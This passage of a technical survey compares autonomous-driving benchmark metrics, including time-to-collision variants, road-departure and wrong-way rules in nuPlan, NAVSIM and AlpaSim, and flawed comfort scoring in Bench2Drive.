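An even simpler measure is minimum distance, the smallest gap that occurs during the drive. Criticality Metrics also defines a version based on predicted movements. Criticality Metrics' *PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)* describes another TTC variant, which assumes that the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed while the car ahead brakes at a constant rate.

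The table below applies these measures to four made-up situations. "Closing in" and "tailgating" are the examples with gaps of 8 and 4 metres. In the close pass, the ego vehicle overtakes a cyclist with 20 cm between them. In the crossing, the ego vehicle drives through a junction at 10 m/s, and 0.4 seconds after it leaves the spot where its path crosses another car's, the other car enters that spot at the same speed. For measures that include hypothetical braking, the braking rate is 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle's reaction time is one second.

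| Measure | Closing in | Tailgating | Close pass | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 1.14 s | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Minimum distance | 8 m so far | 4 m | 0.2 m | 2.8 m |
| Time headway | 0.53 s | 0.27 s | – | – |
| Required deceleration | 3.1 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-encroachment time | – | – | – | 0.4 s |
| Stopping-distance margin | −20.4 m | −11 m | – | – |
| Potential TTC | 0.84 s | 1.15 s | – | – |

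nuPlan's TTC check passes all four situations as they stand. SafetyNet's definition covers three of them but misses the crossing, in which the cars never come within 25 cm of each other and their projected paths never overlap.

The stopping-distance margin also helps explain SafetyNet's headway limit of one second. If both cars have the same speed *v* and the same brakes, their braking distances cancel, and the margin is the gap minus *v* times the reaction time. The ego vehicle can therefore stop safely only if its headway is at least as long as its reaction time. At 15 m/s with a one-second reaction time, it needs a gap of at least 15 metres.

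### Warnings before a crash

In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how well three measures warn of crashes. They simulated 5,050 drives of 400 metres on a straight three-lane highway, and 50 of the drives ended in a crash. For each moment, they used the other cars' actual later movements to work out whether the ego vehicle could still have avoided a crash by any combination of braking and steering. A good measure should warn before a crash becomes unavoidable and give no warning on drives without a crash.

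The measures differ in what they assume will happen next:

- TTC assumes that everyone carries on as before.
- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that the others carry on as before while the ego vehicle tries to get out of danger. It gives a warning if this takes too much acceleration.
- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), which the US road safety agency NHTSA proposed, assumes that one other vehicle makes the most dangerous move possible and the ego vehicle responds as well as it can.

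MPrISM detected the largest share of dangerous moments but gave more false alarms. For example, it warned when the ego vehicle overtook a car in the next lane, because that car could have swerved. PCM detected more dangerous moments than TTC, with a similar proportion of false alarms. TTC did worst overall. It gave no warning when a car cut in from the next lane, because that car was not yet ahead of the ego vehicle. Yan and colleagues also examined a real crash at a roundabout in Michigan, where a car entered without giving way. MPrISM warned 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable and PCM 0.5 seconds before, while TTC gave no warning.

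TTC does worse in these results than nuPlan's version of it would have. Yan and colleagues used the single-lane formula, which considers only a car within 2 metres to either side of the ego vehicle's line. nuPlan also projects the boxes of crossing cars, so it might have detected the roundabout crash. It would probably still detect some cut-ins late, because it ignores cars alongside while the ego vehicle keeps to its lane.

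Yan and colleagues also count any warning on a crash-free drive as a false alarm. They left near misses out because they saw no objective way to define them. But a benchmark is meant to count near misses, so a measure could score badly in this study partly because it detects them. The study is therefore better evidence about which crashes TTC fails to anticipate than about how many of its warnings are pointless.

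Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on pointless warnings. Their measure is the smallest acceleration the ego vehicle needs to avoid a collision, either by braking or by steering into a free lane. Including steering can greatly reduce the required acceleration at high speed. If a gap of 20 metres is closing at 20 m/s, avoiding the crash by braking takes 10 m/s², more than most cars can achieve. Moving 2 metres sideways in the one second available takes only 4 m/s².

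They applied the measure to drone recordings of more than 110,500 vehicles on German motorways. A TTC filter picked out 111 potentially dangerous scenes, most with a minimum TTC of around one second. Only 7 of them required more than 3.4 m/s², a limit Wang and colleagues took from earlier research. In one of the other scenes, TTC fell to 0.09 seconds and headway to 0.05 seconds, but the car never needed more than 0.82 m/s² because it was already moving into the next lane.

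That scene may not have been harmless. At 30 m/s, a headway of 0.05 seconds is a gap of 1.5 metres, which leaves no room for a mistake. Required acceleration measures how easily a perfect driver could avoid a collision, and a planner that often needs perfect driving to avoid one is unsafe.

### Imagining that the car ahead brakes

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) examines how often time to collision (TTC) is infinite, using aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. The recordings contain 745,540 instances of one vehicle following another at a given moment. In 51% of them, TTC was infinite because the follower was not faster than the vehicle ahead.

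Laughter's alternative imagines that the vehicle ahead brakes at once. The follower keeps its present acceleration until its reaction time is over, and then brakes too. If the gap is *g*₀ at the start and shrinks to *s* at its smallest, the risk is

*R* = 1 − *s* / *g*₀

with values limited to the range from 0 to 1. A risk of 1 means a collision. In the main version, both vehicles brake at 6 m/s² and the reaction takes one second.

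The follower's acceleration can determine whether the cars collide. Suppose two cars are travelling at 12 m/s, 14 metres apart. If the follower is holding its speed when the car ahead brakes, it stops with 2 metres to spare, so *R* is 0.86. If the follower is instead accelerating at 1 m/s², it reaches 13 m/s before it brakes and hits the car ahead at about 2.6 m/s. In both cases, TTC is infinite and the headway is the same.

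In the Nanjing data, the imagined braking led to a collision in 14.7% of all instances and in 7.6% of those with infinite TTC. A longer TTC bound would hardly help to find these collisions, because they occurred in 14.4% of instances with a TTC of at least 1.25 seconds and in 13.6% of those with a TTC of at least 4 seconds.

Laughter also reports that the measure gives a non-zero risk in 98.8% of the instances with infinite TTC. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when a vehicle brakes and the one behind takes a second to react, the gap nearly always shrinks, and any shrinkage makes *R* greater than zero.

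More seriously, the results depend heavily on the assumed braking and reaction times. Laughter tried 27 combinations, and the share of instances that TTC rated as safe but that led to an imagined collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. Raising the reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increased the average share from 6.1% to 38.7%. A benchmark that adopted such a measure would have to fix these values in advance, because its near-collision counts could otherwise vary widely.

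Because the recordings contain no crashes, Laughter used simulation to test whether the measure relates to actual collisions. The simulated followers used the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings from timid to aggressive. When the car ahead braked at 6 m/s² from a gap of 12 to 20 metres, the collision rate rose from 22% among the followers with the lowest acceleration to 60% among those with the highest. Laughter interprets this as evidence that acceleration into a gap causes collisions. However, the comparison held the gap and the braking fixed but not the follower's speed or driving style, which may explain some of the rise.

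The measure also underestimated the danger. It predicted contact in 16.5% of the simulated tests, but contact occurred in 30.2%, because the followers braked more gently than it assumed. With the model's default settings, however, the followers kept such large gaps that none crashed, and the test could not reveal any risk.

### How the threshold changes the count

Besides nuPlan's 0.95 seconds, studies have used TTC bounds of 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 4 seconds. The choice of bound can determine whether a planner appears to have improved.

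Suppose the smallest TTCs in six drives with an old planner are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds. A new planner raises the three lowest to 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 seconds and leaves the others unchanged. Near collisions fall from three to none with a bound of 0.95 seconds, but stay at six with a bound of 1.5 seconds. Another planner might leave the three lowest unchanged and raise the others above 1.5 seconds. It would show no improvement with the shorter bound and a 50% reduction in near collisions with the longer one.

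Yan and colleagues varied the warning threshold of MPrISM, another time-to-collision measure, from 0.1 to 4 seconds. Longer thresholds caught more dangerous moments but produced more false alarms. A threshold of 0.8 seconds gave the best balance in their data, though another value could work better for a different mix of traffic.

The braking required at any fixed TTC bound also depends on speed. The required deceleration equals the closing speed *c* divided by twice the TTC. At nuPlan's bound of 0.95 seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s needs to brake at only 1.1 m/s², while one closing at 15 m/s needs 7.9 m/s², about the most a car can do. At higher closing speeds, a car that crosses the bound cannot brake in time and will crash unless it swerves or the other party moves, so the near-collision check adds little to the collision count.

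At low speeds, by contrast, TTC can flag situations that pose little danger. A car that creeps forward in a queue at 0.5 m/s, 40 cm behind a stationary car, has a TTC of 0.8 seconds and fails nuPlan's check, although braking at 0.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. Position errors also affect TTC more at low speeds. An error of 10 cm, common in nuPlan's automatic labels, changes TTC by 0.2 seconds at 0.5 m/s but by only about 0.01 seconds when the gap is closing at 7 m/s.

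A limit on required deceleration would avoid this problem. At a closing speed of *c* m/s, a limit of 4 m/s² is equivalent to a TTC bound of *c*/8 seconds, which is 0.25 seconds at 2 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 15 m/s. The creeping car would pass, and the fast one would fail while it still had time to stop. Catching tailgating at a constant gap would still require a headway limit.

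## Leaving the road and driving the wrong way

Unlike a collision, leaving the road or driving the wrong way doesn't require a second party. Benchmarks detect both events by comparing the ego vehicle's position with a map. The number of events counted therefore depends on what the map contains and on which part of the car has to cross a line.

### What the map calls drivable

Karnchanachari and colleagues describe nuPlan's maps as hand-annotated layers of outlines that show lanes, the connectors that join lanes across a junction, car parks, other drivable areas, and pavements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) state in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the drivable area used for scoring consists of lanes, intersections and parking areas. It excludes pavements and any private driveways that the mapmakers left out.

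A planner in nuPlan receives the map, so it doesn't have to find the edge of the road. PDM-Closed, for example, checks its candidate paths for road departures and wrong-way driving before it picks one. A camera-based planner has to recognise the road's edge in its images, so it may leave the road because it misread the scene rather than because it planned badly.

Human drivers break these rules too. Dauner and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives for 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and scored them as they would a planner's drives. The humans scored 98 out of 100 for staying in the drivable area and 99 for driving in the right direction. PDM-Hybrid, a version of PDM-Closed with a neural network that adjusts the later part of each plan, scored 100 on both when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements.

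A rounded score of 98 means that human drivers left the drivable area in between 17 and 28 of the drives. Some may have clipped a kerb, but others probably used tarmac that the map omits. A difference of a percentage point or two between planners is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the drives. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the four leading entries scored between 94.8 and 100 on this check in replayed traffic.

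### How far out counts as off the road

nuPlan measures how far each corner of the ego vehicle's bounding box is from the nearest drivable area, and it allows 0.3 metres. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a rectangle's corners stick out further than a real car's rounded ones.

Other tests are stricter or more lenient. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts a departure when any of a simulated vehicle's four corners crosses the road's edge. *ReactSim-Bench* checks only the vehicle's centre point. Both apply their tests to the surrounding traffic, but the same tests would work for the ego vehicle. In AlpaSim, as Cho and colleagues describe it, the ego vehicle is off the road if its outline touches a road edge and is not fully inside the lane area. An early CARLA benchmark, described in CARLA's *Driving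 Benchmark Performance Metrics*, counted a departure when more than a set amount of the car's area was outside the road.

Some tests judge whether the car has strayed by its distance from a path instead of by the road's edge. The tests of CCIL, a planner that imitates human drivers, counted a departure when the car was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. SafetyNet's tests set the limit at 10 metres from the route. In addition to its off-road check, AlpaSim stops evaluating when the car is 4 metres or more from the recorded path.

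Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, in a lane 3.5 metres wide with a kerb along its edge. The human driver kept to the middle of the lane. The ego vehicle veers towards the kerb at an angle of 10 degrees until its front corner overhangs the kerb by 0.2 metres, and then by 0.5 metres. Its centre stays in the lane throughout. The last column of the table gives how far a car that stays parallel to the lane can drift sideways from the middle before each rule starts to count a departure.

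| Rule | What counts as a departure | Corner 0.2 m over | Corner 0.5 m over | Parallel drift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner test of Wang and colleagues | A corner crosses the road's edge | Yes | Yes | 0.8 m |
| AlpaSim, off-road check | The outline touches a road edge and is not fully inside the lane area | Yes | Yes | 0.8 m |
| nuPlan | A corner is more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area | No | Yes | 1.1 m |
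| ReactSim-Bench | The centre is outside the drivable area | No | No | 1.75 m |
| CCIL | The car is more than 2 m from the human's path | No | No | 2 m |
| AlpaSim, corridor | The car is 4 m or more from the recorded path | No | No | 4 m |
| SafetyNet | The car is more than 10 m from the route | No | No | 10 m |
| Early CARLA benchmark | The area outside the road exceeds a threshold | 0.12 m² outside | 0.73 m² outside | Depends on the threshold |

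When the car's corner is 0.2 metres over the kerb, the tyre has only just reached it at this angle, because the front wheels are about 0.9 metres behind the bumper. When the corner is 0.5 metres over, the wheel has climbed the kerb. nuPlan's tolerance separates these two positions well. It works less well for a car parallel to the kerb, which still passes when its side is 0.2 metres over, even though two of its wheels are on the pavement.

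An area test would help distinguish the two cars, because the parallel car has 0.9 square metres outside the road, more than seven times as much as the angled car with the same overhang.

The choice of rule for counting departures can reverse a comparison between planners. Suppose planner A lets a corner overhang the kerb by 0.2 metres in ten drives, and planner B drives with its side 0.5 metres over the kerb in five. Under the corner test, A has ten departures and B has five. Under nuPlan's rule, A has none and B has five. Under a centre-point test, neither has any.

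Whether a simulator counts a departure also depends on what lies beside the lane. A car that crosses a painted line onto a wide paved shoulder has left the lane area but has not touched a road edge, so AlpaSim does not count a departure. In nuPlan, the result depends on whether the map includes the shoulder in the drivable area.

The units also differ. ReactSim-Bench reports the share of time steps that vehicles spend off the road, excluding vehicles that started outside the drivable area. The same exclusion would make sense for an ego vehicle whose recording starts in an unmapped driveway. Wang and colleagues report both the share of scenes in which a vehicle leaves the road and the share of moving vehicles that do so. AlpaSim's rate is also a share of scenes.

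CARLA's leaderboard does not count distance driven on the pavement or in an oncoming lane towards route completion. A car that finishes a 1,000-metre route but spends 50 metres of it outside the proper lanes loses 5% of its score. In nuPlan, any such departure reduces the drive's score to zero.

### Distance from a path as a substitute

Corridors are useful where no map of the road's edge exists, because they need only a recorded path, which is always available. Cho and colleagues could report off-road rates for only one of their three open-loop test sets because the other two had no map data.

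However, distance from the path doesn't reliably show whether a car has left the road. In KE:SAI's example, a car swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road but stays inside even the narrowest of these corridors. A normal motorway lane change moves the car about 3.5 metres sideways, which exceeds CCIL's limit but not AlpaSim's. Changing two lanes exceeds both limits, as does taking a different but equally legal turn at a junction.

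SafetyNet could use a limit as wide as 10 metres because its tests already counted contact with the road's edge as a collision. The limit was needed only to identify cars that had lost their route.

Corridor exits are common enough to distort a count of road departures that includes them. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' four runs of 150 AlpaSim scenes, 103 drives ended off the road and 44 ended outside the corridor. Counting both as road departures would overstate the number by 43%.

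AlpaSim also records only whichever of the two checks is triggered first, so road width can change how it classifies the same steady drift to one side. On a wide road, the car may leave the corridor before it reaches the road's edge, and the drive then counts as a corridor exit even though the car was heading off the road. On a narrow road, the drift counts as a road departure.

### Driving against the traffic

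For wrong-way driving, nuPlan measures how far the ego vehicle moves against the direction of its lane within one second. Up to 2 metres costs nothing. Between 2 and 6 metres, the score for the drive is halved, and above 6 metres it is zero. NAVSIM uses the same limits. *When the Score Becomes the Target* gives its formula, in which the scorer adds up the distance the car covers in oncoming traffic over every one-second window and takes the largest total:

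*d* = max over all windows of Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁‖ · *I*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the car's position at step *i*, and *I*ᵢ is 1 if that position is in oncoming traffic and 0 otherwise.

Because the window lasts one second, the distance limits act as speed limits for a car that stays in the wrong lane. A car that drives there for several seconds passes at up to 2 m/s (7 km/h), however far it goes, and gets zero above 6 m/s (22 km/h). For a car that crosses the line only briefly, the result depends on both speed and time. At 15 m/s, a car covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds on the wrong side.

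AlpaSim instead counts a car as being in the wrong lane if its heading differs by more than 120 degrees from the direction of a lane that contains the car's centre. This limit allows a car to cross a lane at a right angle, for example to enter a car park. The distance and duration of the wrong-way driving don't affect the result.

ReactSim-Bench combines both approaches in its rule for surrounding vehicles. To count as driving the wrong way, a vehicle must be moving faster than 1 m/s, be heading more than 75 degrees away from the lane's direction, and have moved more than 2 metres backwards along the lane within one second. These conditions must persist for at least half a second.

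These rules disagree on simple cases:

| Case | nuPlan | AlpaSim | ReactSim-Bench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeps along the oncoming lane at 1.5 m/s for ten seconds | Full marks (1.5 m) | Wrong lane | No violation |
| Reverses in its own lane at 2.5 m/s for three seconds | Half marks (2.5 m) | No event | No violation |
| Cuts a bend at 15 m/s, with its centre over the line for 0.3 seconds | Half marks (4.5 m) | Wrong lane | No violation |
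| Drives down the oncoming lane at 7 m/s for three seconds | Zero (7 m) | Wrong lane | Violation |

Only the last case is a violation under all three rules. The creeping car may be the most worrying of the other cases, because it spends ten seconds where an oncoming driver would not expect it, but nuPlan does not penalise it. Only nuPlan penalises reversing slowly in one's own lane, which is often harmless.

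The 2026 AlpaSim contest gives a score of zero for an at-fault collision, a road departure or a corridor exit, but not for wrong-way driving. Where lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the middle of the oncoming lane is 3.5 metres from the middle of the proper lane, which is inside the 4-metre corridor. A planner could therefore drive a whole scene on the wrong side of an empty road without failing any of the contest's checks.

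### Junctions, merges and parked vans

Inside a junction, the connectors for different movements overlap, so the car's centre may be in several at once. For example, when two cars approach from opposite directions and both turn left, they face opposite directions halfway through their turns. If their connectors overlap there, a rule that checks every lane under a car's centre will find one that runs in the opposite direction, although both drivers are turning correctly.

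NAVSIM's second version therefore leaves positions inside intersections out of the direction check. *When the Score Becomes the Target* applied both versions of the check to the same paths from TransFuser, an established camera-based planner. TransFuser scored 98.0 out of 100 with intersections included and 99.2 without them, so about 60% of its lost points came from inside intersections. Under the second version, a planner can also turn into the wrong side of an intersection without a penalty until it reaches the road beyond.

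Merges can cause errors in both kinds of check. A wrong-way rule should work at most merges, because the two lanes usually point in nearly the same direction, but a ramp that curves back sharply before it joins the main road may point more than 75 degrees away from it. If the map assigns the car to the main road too early, the car meets the heading condition. The two lanes are often separated by a painted wedge that belongs to neither, and a car that cuts across it may have a corner outside the drivable area even though it is on smooth tarmac.

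A parked van is a harder case, because passing it may require the car to enter the oncoming lane. Suppose a van 2 metres wide is parked against the kerb in a lane 3.5 metres wide. If the ego vehicle passes with a gap of half a metre, its centre is 3.45 metres from the kerb, just inside its own lane. With a gap of one metre, its centre is 3.95 metres from the kerb and in the oncoming lane. Only the more careful pass breaks the rule, and at 25 km/h it reduces nuPlan's score for the drive to zero.

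A planner that waits behind the van can also score zero, because nuPlan gives zero to any planner that covers less than 20% of the distance the human covered. PDM-Closed would have to stop there, since it can move at most one metre from the middle of its lane, which is too little to get past. To keep most of its score, a planner would have to pass close to the van or at walking pace.

NAVSIM's second version drops the penalty in such cases if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This is fairer to a planner that passes the van as the human did, but it also excuses a planner that stays in the oncoming lane for no reason. The filter may also leave some penalties in place when the planner only did what the human did. In the Autoware Foundation's adaptation, it drops the penalty only if the human's own score is practically zero. A human who passed the van at 5 m/s would score half,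 so a planner that did the same would apparently still lose half its score.

### A score that leaves direction out

The first version of NAVSIM measured wrong-way driving but did not use it. NAVSIM's documentation gives the PDM Score as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C + 0 DDC) / 12

where NC is the mark for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress, C for comfort and DDC for driving direction. The direction mark has a weight of zero, so it cannot change the result.

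*When the Score Becomes the Target* tests this with pairs of artificial paths. One path in each pair follows the middle of the route. The other has the same speeds but runs 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, in a lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers kept a pair only if both paths avoided at-fault collisions and stayed in the drivable area, had identical scores for time to collision and comfort, and matched in progress to within 0.1 metres. They checked each lane's direction against the map, allowing for left-hand traffic in Singapore.

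This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, and 31 of the 42 had a direction mark of zero. Yet the average PDM Scores of the two groups differed by only 0.000019 out of 1. If the direction mark had been a multiplier in the score, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.797 lower.

The result could be predicted from the formula alone, but the pairs also show that the other checks do not catch the problem indirectly. On a clear stretch of road, a car can drive on the wrong side for four seconds without losing marks for near collisions or for leaving the road. Because the researchers selected pairs that passed the other checks, the test does not show how often real planners drive this way.

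Real planners provide some evidence on that. ReCogDrive, which is built on a vision-language model, comes in versions with two and eight billion parameters. Each version first learned to imitate human drivers and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried out paths and received the PDM Score as its reward. NoRD, another planner of this kind, also trained with that reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* compares the models before and after reinforcement learning, with all marks here converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

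| Planner | Training | PDMS | EPDMS | Direction, version 1 check | Direction, version 2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | Imitation only | 86.3 | 83.4 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | With reinforcement | 90.5 | 85.4 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Imitation only | 86.9 | 84.2 | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | With reinforcement | 90.3 | 85.9 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| NoRD | Imitation only | 73.8 | 71.5 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
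| NoRD | With reinforcement | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.3 | 98.2 |

Both ReCogDrive models scored higher after reinforcement learning but drove the wrong way more often. The smaller model's direction score fell by 1.3 points, which is equivalent to about 160 more scenes with a direction mark of zero in a test set of about 12,000. The marks it lost for direction rose by about 65% under version 1 of the check and by about 150% under version 2.

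NoRD's direction marks improved along with its score, so a reward that ignores direction does not always make them worse. The researchers point out that NoRD started from a much lower level and had more room to improve. By the end of training, its direction marks were close to those of the smaller ReCogDrive model, which had started well above it. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may limit how strangely it can drive.

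Qwen-Drive's results fit the idea that staying close to human paths helps. Its reward includes closeness to the recorded path as well as parts of the PDM Score, and its direction score barely changed, from 98.7 to 98.5. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are few planners to compare and they differ in many ways.

The second version of NAVSIM makes driving direction a gate on the whole score. It also adds a lane-keeping mark, which the planner loses if the car stays more than half a metre from the middle of its route for two seconds outside intersections. This limit is much tighter than any of the road-departure rules, but a planner that breaks it loses only part of its score.

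Including driving direction in the score seems to help when a planner optimises that score directly. TOAD searches for higher-scoring paths each time it plans, without changing the planner's network. When it searched using the first version of the score, the paths with the best predicted scores improved on PDMS but did worse on driving direction. When it used the second version, the paths it finally chose did slightly better on driving direction.

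A gate does not prevent a trade-off between leaving the road and driving the wrong way. In the official test for NAVSIM's second version, reinforcement learning reduced the share of original scenes in which the smaller ReCogDrive model left the road from 17.3% to 9.3%. In the same scenes, the points it lost for driving the wrong way rose from 1.6 to 4.4. The model improved by 46% on road departures alone, but by only about 28% when the two losses are added together, ignoring any overlap. The combined score, which also covers scenes with shifted starting positions, fell from 27.8 to 27.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

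## Acceleration and jerk limits

A benchmark can check for harsh movement using only a record of how the ego vehicle sped up, braked and turned, without a map or other road users. nuPlan calls this check "comfort". Sharan and colleagues count a failed comfort check as a dangerous driving event, just like a collision.

### Six quantities and their limits

nuPlan's check covers six quantities:

- Longitudinal acceleration is the rate at which the car gains speed in the direction it is facing. It is negative when the car brakes.
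- Lateral acceleration is the car's sideways acceleration. In a steady bend it equals *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the bend.
- Yaw rate is the rate at which the car's heading changes. In a steady bend it equals *v*/*r*.
- Yaw acceleration is the rate at which the yaw rate changes. It is high when the steering wheel turns suddenly.
- Longitudinal jerk is the rate at which longitudinal acceleration changes. Passengers feel it as a jolt when the brakes come on.
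- Total jerk is the rate at which the car's overall acceleration changes, with the forward and sideways parts combined.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits, which nuPlan's developers fitted to human driving. For each limit, the last column of the table describes a manoeuvre that just reaches it.

| Quantity | Limit | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration, speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 0 to 50 km/h in 5.8 seconds |
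| Longitudinal acceleration, braking | −4.05 m/s² | 50 km/h to a standstill in 24 metres |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | A bend of 20 metres' radius at 36 km/h |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | A quarter turn in 1.7 seconds |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | From straight ahead to the yaw rate limit in half a second |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | From no braking to the braking limit in one second |
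| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | From 4 m/s² to the left to 4 m/s² to the right in one second |

The limits on lateral acceleration and yaw rate overlap, because lateral acceleration in a steady bend equals speed times yaw rate. The yaw rate limit is stricter below about 5 m/s, and the lateral acceleration limit is stricter above that speed.

A nuPlan drive passes only if all six quantities stay within their limits at every step, a rule that *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes as all-or-nothing. A fifteen-second drive has 150 steps and therefore 900 readings, any one of which can fail it. The size and number of violations make no difference, so a car that brakes at 4.1 m/s² for a tenth of a second gets the same mark as one that brakes at 9 m/s² three times.

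The rule also makes the failure rate depend on the length of the drive. Suppose a planner exceeds a limit once every 100 seconds on average, at random moments. It would fail about 4% of 4-second drives, 14% of 15-second drives and 78% of 150-second drives. Failure rates from benchmarks with different drive lengths are therefore not comparable, even if the limits are the same.

### How a program calculates jerk

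Simulators record a car's motion at fixed intervals, so a program has to estimate jerk from separate readings. The simplest estimate is

*j* = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) / Δ*t*

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are two successive accelerations and Δ*t* is the time between them. Dividing by a short time magnifies small errors. Suppose the readings are wrong by up to 0.2 m/s² either way. If one is 0.2 too high and the next is 0.2 too low, they differ by 0.4 m/s², and at ten readings per second this gives a jerk of 4 m/s³. The car may have held a perfectly constant acceleration, yet it seems to be almost at nuPlan's limit. At twenty readings per second, the same error gives 8 m/s³.

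Calculating jerk from positions is worse, because the program has to take differences three times, first to get speed, then acceleration, then jerk. At ten readings per second, position errors of one millimetre can produce an apparent jerk of 8 m/s³.

nuPlan deals with this by smoothing. It uses a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a parabola to a run of neighbouring readings and takes the value or slope of the fitted curve instead of the raw data. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, nuPlan smooths acceleration over eight readings (0.8 seconds) and calculates jerk over fifteen (1.5 seconds). With fifteen readings, errors of up to 0.2 m/s² can add at most 0.4 m/s³ to the result, a tenth of what they can add without smoothing.

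Smoothing also makes real jolts look weaker. The table shows this for a car that goes from no braking to 4 m/s² of braking. The smoothed values come from applying a fifteen-reading filter to exact accelerations, so nuPlan's separate smoothing of the acceleration could shift them slightly.

| Time to reach 4 m/s² of braking | Jerk without smoothing | Jerk with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.0 m/s³ (pass) | 3.4 m/s³ (pass) |
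| 0.8 seconds | 5.0 m/s³ (fail) | 3.6 m/s³ (pass) |
| 0.1 seconds | 40 m/s³ (fail) | 4.0 m/s³ (pass) |

The limit separates the first two cases without smoothing, but all three pass once jerk is smoothed, including hard, abrupt braking that would throw passengers forward. A sudden change in acceleration of 4 m/s² gives a smoothed jerk of about 4 m/s³, no matter how quickly it happens, and a change of 5 m/s² gives about 5 m/s³.

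The jerk limit of 4.13 m/s³ therefore adds almost nothing when a car brakes from a steady speed, because braking hard enough to exceed it would also exceed the braking limit of 4.05 m/s². The jerk limit matters mainly when a car switches abruptly between speeding up and braking. For example, switching from accelerating at 1.5 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s² exceeds the jerk limit but not the acceleration or braking limit.

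### Comfort scores that reward standing still

Bench2Drive adapts nuPlan's check for its routes in the CARLA simulator. These routes take much longer than a nuPlan drive, so nearly every planner would fail nearly every route if exceeding a limit once failed the whole route. Bench2Drive therefore splits each route into one-second segments and reports the share in which the car stayed within all the limits.

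Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the program that does this:

- CARLA reports yaw rate in degrees per second, but nuPlan's limits are in radians, and the program doesn't convert between them. The limit of 0.95 radians per second, which is 54 degrees per second, becomes 0.95 degrees per second. At 10 m/s, a car exceeds it in any bend with a radius of less than 600 metres.
- The program smooths the yaw rate, calls the result yaw acceleration and compares it with 1.93. This is a looser limit on practically the same number, so it has almost no effect, and the program never checks the real yaw acceleration.
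- It smooths over only seven readings, which is 0.35 seconds in CARLA. Errors of 0.2 m/s² can then add up to 1.7 m/s³ to the jerk.
- It smooths each segment separately. At the ends of a segment the filter has readings on only one side, which makes the calculated slope less reliable.
- It assumes ten readings per second, but CARLA records twenty.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write that the last error doubles all the jerks, but that does not follow from their description. If acceleration changes by 0.2 m/s² between readings 0.05 seconds apart, the jerk is 4 m/s³. A program that assumes ten readings per second divides by 0.1 seconds instead and gets 2 m/s³, so the error would halve the jerk and hide violations. The jerk would double only if the program used a time step that was too short, so the direction of this error is uncertain. The units error is enough to explain why moving cars almost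 always failed, because even a slight steering correction can turn a car by one degree per second.

A stationary car passes every check. Suppose a planner drives for 60 seconds and passes in 12 of the 60 segments, which gives it a score of 20%. If it then gets stuck for another 60 seconds, it passes in 72 of 120 segments, and its score rises to 60%. On one route that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined in detail, the score rose only while the car was standing still. Three seconds of slight movement in the middle of a stop counted as uncomfortable.

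In runs of eight planners on all 220 routes, the correlation between the comfort score and the time spent standing still was 0.97. Correcting the code reduced it to 0.66. The remaining correlation came from the one-second segments, which a stationary car continues to accumulate.

They therefore divided each route by distance, into 100 equal parts of one or two metres. A part counts as comfortable if the car stays within the limits throughout, and standing still adds no parts. They also pooled the parts from all routes, so a route on which the car soon got stuck no longer counts as much as a completed one. The correlation with standing still fell to 0.06.

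The table lists the planners in order of their original comfort scores. The figures for UniAD and VAD come from runs with corrected navigation, in which Bench2Drive could not replace the planners' own steering.

| Planner | Time standing still | Original comfort score (rank) | Score with corrected code | Score by distance (rank) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 (1) | 56.8 | 37.2 (5) | 46.2 |
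| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 (2) | 79.1 | 72.9 (2) | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 (3) | 36.8 | 25.9 (8) | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 25% | 22.8 (4) | 61.4 | 71.8 (3) | 81.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 (5) | 32.6 | 35.8 (6) | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 19.6 (6) | 26.0 | 29.2 (7) | 94.5 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 (7) | 70.2 | 76.0 (1) | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 (8) | 23.5 | 50.3 (4) | 87.2 |

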